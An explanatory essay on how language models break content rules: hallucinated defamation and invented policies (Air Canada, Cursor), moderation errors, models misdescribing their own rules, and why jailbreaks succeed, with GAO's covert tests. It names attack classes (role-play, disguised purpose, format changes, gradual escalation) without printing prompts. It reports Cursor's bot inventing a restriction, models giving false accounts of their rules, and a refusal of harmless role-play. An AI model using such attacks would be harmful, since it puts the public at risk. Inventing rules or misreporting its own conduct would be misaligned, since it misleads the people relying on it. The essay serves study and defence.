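A chatbot that confidently gives a voter the wrong polling date breaks a rule against election misinformation, whatever caused the mistake. Similarly, one that gives a wrong dosage breaks a rule against false medical claims. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a lawsuit by a man who alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. No court has yet tested the allegation.

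Defamation cases are better documented. Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements he attributes to its AI tools. They include accusations of sexual assault and claims that he was convicted of violating a restraining order and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. According to the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Starbuck alleges that the tools also fabricated sources for their claims. Google does not contend that the statements are true. Starbuck says he first alerted Google in December 2023 to false statements about him, and that such statements continued after he wrote to its lawyers in summer 2025.

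On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case. At this stage, a plaintiff in Delaware only has to allege facts under which he could conceivably win, so the ruling does not decide whether Google is liable. If Starbuck counts as a public figure, he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. In mid-September, *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) was still discussing Starbuck's theory of how to prove this. The court also left open who received the 22 statements, and it may have been only Starbuck.

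The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI Overviews, which summarise search results, had falsely connected two publishers with scams and subscription traps. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) reproduces a news report on the ruling. The court found that the software had confused the publishers with other companies, and that none of the linked pages made the connection. Google argued that users could check those pages themselves, but the court replied that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally remove liability for it.

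A Georgia court was more lenient in May 2025, in a case over ChatGPT output stating that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* reports that the court ruled for OpenAI because the company's warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not take the output as fact, and because the company had not been negligent. Google cited this decision against Starbuck. Judge Adams answered that the Georgia court had ruled after the parties gathered evidence, and that she did not yet know which warnings Google's users had seen, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026).

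A content rule can fail even when the developer is not liable. The false accusation against Walters reached a user, so it would be a missed violation under a rule against false accusations, even though OpenAI was not liable to Walters.

### Policies that nobody made

A business that uses a chatbot for customer service normally wants it to state its policies correctly. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets, applied for the discount within the 90 days, and did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

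Moffatt brought a small claim against Air Canada at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

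The decision doesn't establish that Air Canada's chatbot hallucinated, though commentators often cite the case as an example of hallucination, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) does. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence at all. An employee may have written the wrong answer into a script. The ruling is still relevant to hallucination because the tribunal's reasoning about responsibility does not depend on how the chatbot worked.

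In a case from April 2025, a language model was clearly at fault. Cursor, an AI coding tool, was logging users out when they switched between devices. Those who contacted customer support received an email from "Sam", which Fortune identifies as an AI-powered bot, saying that this was expected under a new login policy. The email described one device per subscription as "a core security feature", according to eWeek. Cursor had no such policy. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions before co-founder Michael Truell explained that they could use several machines.

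Air Canada's chatbot offered a discount that the airline did not give, so the airline had to pay. Cursor's bot made the opposite error by announcing a restriction that did not exist, and customers who believed it would have stopped doing something the company allowed. A company can check answers about its own policies more easily than accusations against strangers, because it has the correct text on file.

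### Errors by models that moderate

Online platforms and AI developers also use language models to decide whether text from people or other models breaks a rule. If a moderating model mistakes harmless text for a violation, that text is wrongly blocked.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul et al., 2026) tested this on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third researcher settled their disagreements. A quarter of the posts were a random sample of ordinary traffic, and the researchers judged only 2.7% of these harmful. Each model received a version of Bluesky's policy, about 3,000 words long, that included detailed rules from the company that automates some of Bluesky's labels. The table gives the results for the random sample.

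| System | Flagged posts that were harmful | Harmful posts that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% |

More than two thirds of GPT-5.6's flags were therefore wrong by the researchers' standard. It flagged fewer than 4% of the harmless posts, but harmful posts were so rare that the false flags still outnumbered the correct ones. The sample contained fewer than 30 harmful posts, so the percentages in the right-hand column could easily shift by several points in another sample.

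The models did much better on posts that Bluesky had already labelled as violations. On these, 87% or 88% of their flags were correct, and they found at least 96% of the harmful posts. None of the four models flagged any of the 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as newspapers and universities. On this evidence, models can enforce a detailed policy much more thoroughly than Bluesky's current system, but a platform that removed every post they flagged would remove many harmless ones.

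Detailed instructions helped. Adding detailed rules to the short definitions of the forbidden categories roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged. Examples of past decisions had mixed effects. With typical examples in place of written rules, Gemma 4 found 92% of the harmful random posts, but only 31% of its flags were correct.

Llama Guard 4, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe prompts and outputs, performed worse than the general-purpose model it was built from. Using its own list of harms, it flagged about 15% of the posts from verified organisations, all of them harmless. With Bluesky's policy in its instructions, it still flagged about 4%. Llama Guard was not designed for social media, so these figures may overstate its errors in a chatbot, but they suggest that a guard trained on one set of rules adapts poorly to another.

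Some of these errors come from borderline posts rather than hallucination. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, for example, both flagged a crude insult to Christ, but Gemma classed it as intolerance and Qwen as rudeness. The researchers asked both models to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions. The models tended to cite the same rules when they agreed on a label and considerably different ones when they disagreed. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better in each disagreement, and they often disagreed with each other. A false flag may therefore come from a misreading of the post or a defensible reading of a vague rule, and the error rates in the table do not separate the two.

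Models also differ in the kind of error they make. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderating models, found that Llama-3.1-8B raised a false alarm on 85% of harmless content and missed only 8% of harmful content. OLMo had a low false-alarm rate but missed more harmful content than any other model tested. A business that replaced one model with another could therefore change how strictly it enforces a rule, even if the rule stays the same.

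### Whether a moderator gives the same verdict twice

Overall error rates barely change when researchers repeat a test. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran a range of moderation systems five times each, mostly at temperature 0, the least random setting. The standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points. In *Safety-Flag*, error rates were similarly stable across three runs with different random seeds.

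A guard's average accuracy can stay the same while its verdicts on individual posts change. Suppose it wrongly blocks 50 posts on Monday but allows them on Tuesday, when it wrongly blocks 50 others that it had allowed on Monday. Its accuracy is the same on both days, but it has treated 100 users inconsistently.

Two studies of models that compare the quality of answers suggest that a model's verdict can change when it judges the same input again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 50 comparisons ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. The overall winner never changed, but the model gave inconsistent verdicts on 10 of the 50 items. On those ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of outcomes on individual prompts changed in an identical rerun. It deliberately compared two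 closely matched models, which makes changes more likely.

Neither study tested moderation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* hypothesizes that such instability might matter in safety review, especially in contested cases. Majumdar and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on moderation. When they changed how much of the policy a model received, 95–96% of its decisions stayed the same, which suggests that most decisions are robust and a few depend on how the platform presents its rules.

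### False accounts of a model's own conduct

A developer or user may ask a model which rules it follows, or why it refused a request. Safety training doesn't give the model a list of rules to consult, so its answer may sound plausible but not match what it does.

In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models five questions about their policies in each of 45 categories of potentially harmful requests. The questions included whether the models made exceptions and whether the framing of a request mattered. In separate conversations, Mittal sent the models requests from those categories and checked whether their responses matched the stated policies.

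DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it always refused religious proselytising. It then complied with all ten requests in that category, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as a path to enlightenment. The model described a prohibition that it did not apply, and because the content is harmless, a failure to recognise danger does not explain the mismatch.

| Model | Categories in which it claimed to refuse everything | Consistency with its stated rules |
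|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 44% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 0.25 |

A score of 1 would mean that a model always behaved as it said it would. The score for o4-mini, the only reasoning model tested, excludes 13 categories in which its answers were too vague to check, often because it declined to describe its policy.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. The main test set contains 450 requests in plain wording and 9,000 altered versions, such as requests in dialect, with misspellings or in another language. DeepSeek refused 66% of the plain requests but only 14% of the altered ones. Mittal also acknowledges that the questionnaire, which requires precise answers, may push models towards absolute claims. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models tested, also classified the stated rules, although the paper describes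 the classifier as external to the four. A second classifier, GPT-4o, agreed with it on 86.7% of the rules, so this overlap probably had little effect on the main result.

The reasons models give for refusing may also be unreliable. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models attributed refusals to the length of the text, content policies, unverified information or legal risk. The researchers treat these explanations as language the models learned to use when refusing, not as evidence of the actual cause. For instance, some models cited legal risk, but the researchers doubt that Wikipedia's content exposes companies to much liability.

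Sometimes a separate filter makes the decision instead of the model. In Mittal's test, a filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked at least one request before o4-mini could answer. Unless the developer records such a block in the conversation, the model can only guess what happened if a user later asks about it.

Starbuck's lawsuit relies partly on self-reports of this kind. He alleges that Google AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users, and that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google calls the user count unreliable because Starbuck accuses the same software of constant fabrication in the rest of his complaint. Judge Adams accepted the count for now because it was possible that the software tracked its users and reported the number correctly. A language model could reliably report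 such a figure only if someone gave it the usage records or connected it to them, and an exact number is not evidence that anyone did.

### Hard cases

A true statement can break a rule if the rule relies on a mistaken authority. Suppose a platform forbids health claims that contradict an agency's guidance, and the guidance is wrong on one point. A model that states the correct finding breaks the rule without hallucinating, so making the model more accurate on that point would produce more violations. A model that repeats the guidance complies but misinforms the user.

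Other statements are mostly true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes suits against Google and X by Sergii Grybniak, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. The court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations for trial, and he settled without admitting them. He alleges that AI outputs included the claim that a federal court had found that he committed fraud. The public record contained the accusation but no such finding. A guard that only checked whether reliable sources connected his name with fraud would have let the statement through.

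A false statement in requested fiction may break a content rule without being a hallucination. For example, a user might ask for a story in which a real senator takes a bribe. The story may break a rule against defamation, particularly if someone posts the passage without saying that it is fiction. If the user asks for a historical novel with accurate dates, however, a wrong date is a hallucination.

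A model can break a content rule by stating a fact that used to be correct. If a shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 and its assistant still says 60, the assistant breaks a rule requiring it to state current policy. The model has not invented anything, so the natural remedy is to give it newer information, but that may not be enough. *STALE* (2026) tests whether AI agents, which use language models to carry out multi-step tasks, recognise that information in their memory is no longer valid. In a small set of repeated tests, every model's overall accuracy stayed well below 60%.

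### Accuracy errors and enforcement failures

A hallucination is an ordinary accuracy error, not a failure of enforcement, when no content rule covers the falsehood. A general assistant that names Sydney as the capital of Australia has made a mistake, but it has not broken a policy against fraud, defamation or help with weapons.

The objection is also partly right about the remedy. Training Cursor's bot to refuse more requests would not have given it the company's correct login policy. The bot needed either that policy or an instruction to pass the question to a person when it lacked the answer.

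If a rule requires statements to be true, an inaccurate statement breaks it, and a person whom the statement accuses is affected the same way whether or not an attacker prompted it. When a model moderates content, its verdict enforces the rule, so a mistaken verdict blocks permitted text or lets forbidden text through.

It is less clear whether false self-reports break content rules. DeepSeek's claim that it never helps with proselytising harmed nobody in Mittal's test, and no developer is known to have given it that rule. But Mittal says businesses increasingly use such statements in their documentation. A business that copied this one would be promising its customers a restriction that the model does not apply.

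## What a jailbreak is and why safety training leaves room for it

In a jailbreak, the user designs the input to make a model break a content rule. A model can also break a rule by hallucinating, even when the user wants an honest answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) also makes purpose part of the definition.

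*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak more narrowly than NIST does. An attacker modifies a prompt that the model has learned to refuse, in order to get an answer to the original. Tricking a shop's bot into discussing a competitor would not count, because the rule against it comes from the shop's system prompt and not from the model's training. NIST's definition would include it. The wider definition suits content rules better, since many businesses set theirs in system prompts.

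### Prompt injection, uncovered misuse and retraining

In prompt injection, the instructions come from material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim rather than the attacker. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to forward private files. NIST attributes this weakness to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

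The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. NIST adds to the confusion by using "direct prompt injection" for cases where a user's own instructions override the system prompt. The two problems can also occur together, if the hidden text in a prompt injection contains a jailbreak. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) reports that Meta considers prompt injection unsolved, and quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, saying the same in October 2025.

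Something close to prompt injection can happen by accident. ACM Queue describes a customer-service model that receives an internal price list so it can offer a customer a discount. The model might paste the whole list into its reply, although no one asked it to.

Some misuse breaks no rule. If a shop's only rule for its bot is not to discuss competitors, a student who gets the bot to write an essay has misused it but hasn't jailbroken it. If someone asks plainly for forbidden content and the model complies, that is a missed violation rather than a jailbreak. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 answered one of 32 harmful prompts that they submitted unaltered.

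Someone who can change a model's weights can train the refusals out of it. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention. Some researchers also call it jailbreaking, but the difference matters for enforcement because a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the attacker must find an input that works, while a retrained model may comply with a plain request.

### Competing aims and gaps in coverage

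In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks that NIST and many researchers have since adopted. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from the two companies' safety tests. For every prompt, at least one of their attacks worked on each model.

The paper's first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse forbidden requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can make them conflict by adding instructions that look harmless and leave little room for a refusal. Training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions, so it tends to follow them. After a compliant start, an abrupt refusal would be an unlikely continuation in the text the model learned from.

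To test this, the researchers altered their own attacks. One attack succeeded on 22% of the prompts against GPT-4, but on only 6% after they replaced its key phrase with a neutral one. Another fell from 25% to zero when they reversed its instructions. The prompt set was small, so these differences amount to only five and eight answers. Still, the altered attacks also contained extra instructions, so the extra text alone does not explain why the originals worked.

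The other explanation is mismatched generalization, which occurs because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore learn to read a rare language or an unusual letter encoding without ever seeing a refusal in it. It then uses its general ability to respond to a request in that form, without the habit of refusing.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, could not read one such encoding, and 91% of its responses to encoded requests were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read it and complied with 34% of the forbidden requests, so greater ability made the model less safe in this respect. Role-play attacks, however, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

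Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not close either gap. A common training method rewards preferred answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, so safety competes with pretraining even during safety training. Each new ability also gives developers another kind of input to cover. The researchers argue that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a safeguard cannot flag a forbidden request written in an encoding it cannot read.

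They had no access to the models' weights or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. The two explanations are also broad enough to fit almost any successful attack after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons for these failures are still not sufficiently understood, and tries to refine the explanations by examining which kinds of language each stage of training covers.

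*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested whether attacks that a model resists separately can succeed in combination, and claims to have confirmed the gap in coverage. But combining attacks may also strengthen the conflict between aims, so either explanation could account for this result. In Mittal's study of stated policies, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused altered requests much less often than plain ones, although some of the alterations, such as misspellings and dialect, gave it no new reason to comply. A gap in coverage explains those failures better than a conflict between aims does.

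Some jailbreaks don't depend on faulty training. Suppose a rule lets researchers receive information that it withholds from others. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, and the text of the request doesn't show whether the claim is true. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* classes a stated research purpose under competing objectives, but even a model that applied the rule perfectly to what it was told could give the information to a liar. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, similarly says that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones.

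### The broad classes of attack

In role-play, the user asks the model to adopt a character whose traits conflict with the model's rules. The user can also disguise the purpose of a forbidden request by presenting it as part of an acceptable activity. In gradual escalation, the user begins with a harmless conversation and moves toward the forbidden content in small steps. Finally, the user can change the wording or format of a request to one that the model understands but that its safety training may not have covered.

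Attackers often combine these classes, and the most effective attacks Wei and colleagues tested were combinations. GAO also describes automated attacks, in which AI systems reword a request and judge the results until a version gets through. Helm and colleagues point out that a defender has to anticipate many strategies, while an attacker needs only one that works.

An ACM Queue article argues that gradual escalation also works on people, so a model trained to continue text as a human would is behaving correctly when such an attack succeeds. It also argues that the resulting tension with ethical guidelines is inherent in language models. This is a fair description of pretraining, but safety training aims at something other than imitating an average person. Pretraining therefore explains where the weakness comes from, but it doesn't follow that developers can't reduce it.

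### Safety that depends on the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more specific weakness. It compares safety-trained versions of two small open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with the pretrained versions. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

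The researchers then gave the pretrained models, which had received no safety training, the opening words of a refusal as the start of their answers. Without these words, the models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions. When the answers started with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect by making a refusal's first few words more probable.

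To test this, Qi and colleagues fed the same harmful answers to both versions of each model, token by token. At each position they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which is zero when the sets are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When the researchers had the safety-trained models continue from longer and longer portions of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

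The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers rarely start with harmful content and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model generates itself. If those nearly always start with a refusal, training hardly ever penalises what the model would have written after a different opening.

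This helps explain why very different attacks succeed. An attacker can use the prompt to influence the opening words of the answer, and random sampling may occasionally produce a compliant opening. Retraining also changes the opening tokens most. Training the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six weight updates.

Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They also trained a model on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to several common attacks. So the shallowness results at least partly from training methods, which developers can change. The measurements come from models with about seven billion weights, so they cannot show how shallow safety training is in the much larger systems of 2026.

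### Can a prompt bring back what training has reduced?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it back. They treat the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a blend of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

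The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes it small. A prompt then shifts the balance in the same way that evidence shifts the odds in Bayes' theorem. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that is much more typical of the ill-behaved part therefore gives that part more weight in the answer. If α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is about 148 times as probable under P₋ as under P₊, the ill-behaved part has a weight of about 2% after two sentences, 77% after three and 99.8% after four.

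In the theorem, β stands for the minimum average amount by which each sentence separates the two parts, measured as a natural logarithm. (The factor of 148 corresponds to a β of 5.) A prompt that brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the ill-behaved part's level exists with a length, in sentences, of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The required prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so reducing α helps little. In the example, making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer would lengthen the required prompt by only about 1.4 sentences. A protective system prompt lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the system prompt's length. Generating n answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences.

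Conversation makes a model somewhat harder to jailbreak, because each well-behaved reply becomes part of the model's context and makes further good behaviour more likely. The user then has to write more in total than in a single prompt. Gradual escalation may avoid this, since a user who never provokes a refusal builds up a record of replies that comply with their requests.

The theorem follows from its premises, but some of them are hard to satisfy. Wolf and colleagues show that any distribution can be split into two parts, but their proof requires the ill-behaved part to behave badly, on average, after every possible prompt. Real sources of bad text are seldom that consistent. Someone who writes abusive posts may also write good recipes, and a part of the model that imitated this person would not meet the condition.

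The two parts must also remain distinguishable as the prompt grows. If the well-behaved part adapted to a long abusive prompt by assigning a higher probability to further abuse, each additional abusive sentence would shift the odds less and less. The researchers say the proof still holds if the difference between the parts shrinks slowly. They measured the difference between Llama 2 13B chat and a copy they had trained to be disagreeable, and found a β of about 20.

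That copy stood in for the ill-behaved part of a real model, which nobody knows how to extract. Prompts taken from the copy's text turned the original model's behaviour negative after about three sentences, close to the predicted number. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism for a general manner such as agreeableness, and an appendix reports a repeat of the experiment for hostility to immigration.

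The theory scores each sentence for good or bad behaviour and guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, which isn't what many content rules are meant to prevent. An insulting sentence may already break a rule against abuse, but a rule against dangerous technical help is meant to stop a usable answer, which may take many correct sentences. The theory also assumes that the weights don't change and doesn't cover a separate guard that blocks the output. Proofs about guards use different assumptions.

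A very low rate of bad behaviour in ordinary tests is weak evidence of safety, because a prompt can change the odds by a factor of millions. But the argument doesn't prove that every current system has a jailbreak for every forbidden output. Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the pretrained one. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

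### Models that assess a request before answering

Developers have trained some reasoning models to consider a request against written rules before they answer. This could reduce both problems that Wei and colleagues identified. A model that can decode an unusual request can also write down what the request is for and compare that description with a rule. If two aims conflict, the written rule may state which should take priority. The decision to refuse also no longer has to depend on the first few words of the answer.

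*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, citing Qi and colleagues. It trains a model to produce an assessment and an explicit decision before its response. The measured difference between the trained and untrained versions was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision, and gradually disappeared after it.

The training therefore changed more of the text than a refusal's opening words, but its effect was still concentrated before the response. If the assessment is wrong, the later words may have little protection of their own. The divergence shows where training changed the probabilities, but it does not by itself measure how many attacks the model resists.

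Written reasoning is also generated text, and the model reads it alongside the user's text. Willison discusses research on "role confusion", in which a model misidentifies whose text it is reading. The researchers found that this confusion could lead gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, to override its training. When they reworded attacks to look less like text the model associates with a particular role, the average attack success rate in their data fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have seen almost no difference in meaning.

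This is a serious problem for a model meant to consult rules, because it has to recognise which rules are genuine. o4-mini's consistency in Mittal's study was more encouraging, but one reasoning model is too few to show that reasoning caused it.

### When the same words may or may not be a jailbreak

An input designed to make a model break its rules is a jailbreak, even if a safety researcher wrote it to test the model's safeguards. Wei and colleagues built attacks for this purpose and shared their preliminary results with OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing. If a developer authorises such a test, the researcher has not broken the usage policy, but a successful attack still shows that the safeguard failed.

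A toxicologist who truthfully explains her work to get information is not jailbreaking the model. If the rule permits the information for that purpose, her explanation helps the model apply the rule correctly. The same message would be a jailbreak if the sender were lying.

Rephrased questions are similarly hard to classify. Suppose a nurse asks about a dangerous dose of a medicine, is refused, and asks again more clearly. If the rule allows her question, the refusal was a wrongful block and the new wording corrected it. If the rule forbids the answer but she doesn't know that, an answer is a missed violation but not a jailbreak. It is a jailbreak if she knows the answer is forbidden and rewords the question to get around the rule. People who write in a dialect or make spelling mistakes may get past a safeguard on the first attempt without knowing it exists.

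A novelist may ask a model for a convincing scene about a poisoner. Most of what the scene needs, such as the character's nerves and fear of discovery, breaks no rule against dangerous instructions. If the novelist sincerely asks for technical accuracy and the model supplies a working method, the rule has failed, even though nobody tried to break it. The method would be as dangerous to publish as one an attacker obtained by pretending to write a novel.

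Developers can't solve this by refusing all fiction or role-play. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request framed as the same role-play. That refusal would have wrongly blocked a novelist, and the model was still vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

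## How well current safeguards hold up against jailbreaks

In 2023, Wei and colleagues found a working attack for every harmful prompt they tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Developers have since extended their safety training and added guards. Outside testers still get past the safeguards of most leading systems, though some now take hours to break instead of minutes. In a large test in July 2026, two models withstood every attack.

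### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning a terrorist attack. All four eventually gave them usable information. GAO released the results on 18 November 2026 in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814).

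One scenario involved an explosive device intended to cause mass casualties, and the other an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. GAO chose the platforms from survey and web traffic data and randomly assigned two to each scenario, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The developers did not know about the tests. GAO did not disclose its prompts or which platform produced which result.

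Every platform refused the investigators' requests at first. Other safeguards removed information and suspended accounts. The investigators got around these safeguards with familiar types of attack: role-play, disguised purposes, changes of format and gradual escalation. Each platform supplied the requested information in less than 12 hours.

In the grid scenario, both platforms removed some information after providing it, as Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* describes. This suggests a safeguard checked the answers too late, since a user can save text before it disappears.

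GAO consulted experts and visited sites to check the results, and concluded that the plans were largely viable, although AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* mentions errors in some of the output. MeriTalk explains that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers and also drew on outside sources and their own experience. Many news reports, less carefully, describe the chatbots as having produced the plans.

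GAO ran only one test on each of the four platforms. It agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons among the platforms. It also noted that the time needed to succeed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. But all four tests succeeded, which proves that the safeguards on each platform can fail.

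Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline for what the investigators could have achieved without a chatbot. Without one, nobody can tell how much the chatbots added to what a person could find with a search engine. This is a serious objection to treating the tests as a measure of danger. It matters less for enforcement, because an output that a content rule forbids is still a missed violation even if the same information is in a library.

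### What the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the company said it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". Google pointed to its policy against dangerous uses and said it expects users to follow it.

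SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates account types differently and that the paid US accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If the company moderates such accounts more lightly, GAO's result may not apply to its other users, though an attacker could buy the same kind of account.

OpenAI referred to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the spec, models should refuse to help when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. This rule depends on the user's purpose, which the investigators were concealing. Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity audits at GAO, said that the technology cannot currently work out the motive behind a question.

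OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused many of the requests or offered safer responses, and asked GAO where the details in the plans had come from. GAO referred OpenAI to the report's methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. OpenAI identified three responses that fell short of its policies. It then resubmitted the requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and says the model refused the prompts that had produced those three responses.

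The replay covered the requests behind 325 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), and has no independent confirmation. By OpenAI's count, less than 1% of the responses broke its policies. GAO instead judged whether the answers together gave an attacker what he needed. A series of acceptable answers can add up to a forbidden result, and a safeguard that checks each answer separately will miss this.

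The replay is also weaker evidence than a new round of testing, because the investigators wrote their prompts in response to the older model's answers. If GPT-6 Astra had refused those prompts in spring, the investigators would have tried different wording. The replay therefore shows that OpenAI closed those three gaps, but not how long the same investigators would need to find others.

### The time an expert needs

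The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, each of which works across a range of forbidden requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they found one in every system they tested. It also says that experts need more time to find one than they used to, though only for certain models and categories of request.

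The largest increase it found was from 10 minutes to 7 hours, between models about six months apart. Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, gives these figures in a talk, and UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes the increase as roughly 40-fold.

Protection depends heavily on the topic. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated on the requests they consider most dangerous, so a figure for biology is weak evidence of how well the same product enforces a rule against harassment, for example. Davies also reports that models with published weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

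Davies found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (an R² of 0.097), and he attributes improvements to the engineering effort that developers put into safeguards. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that larger models would not close the gaps by themselves.

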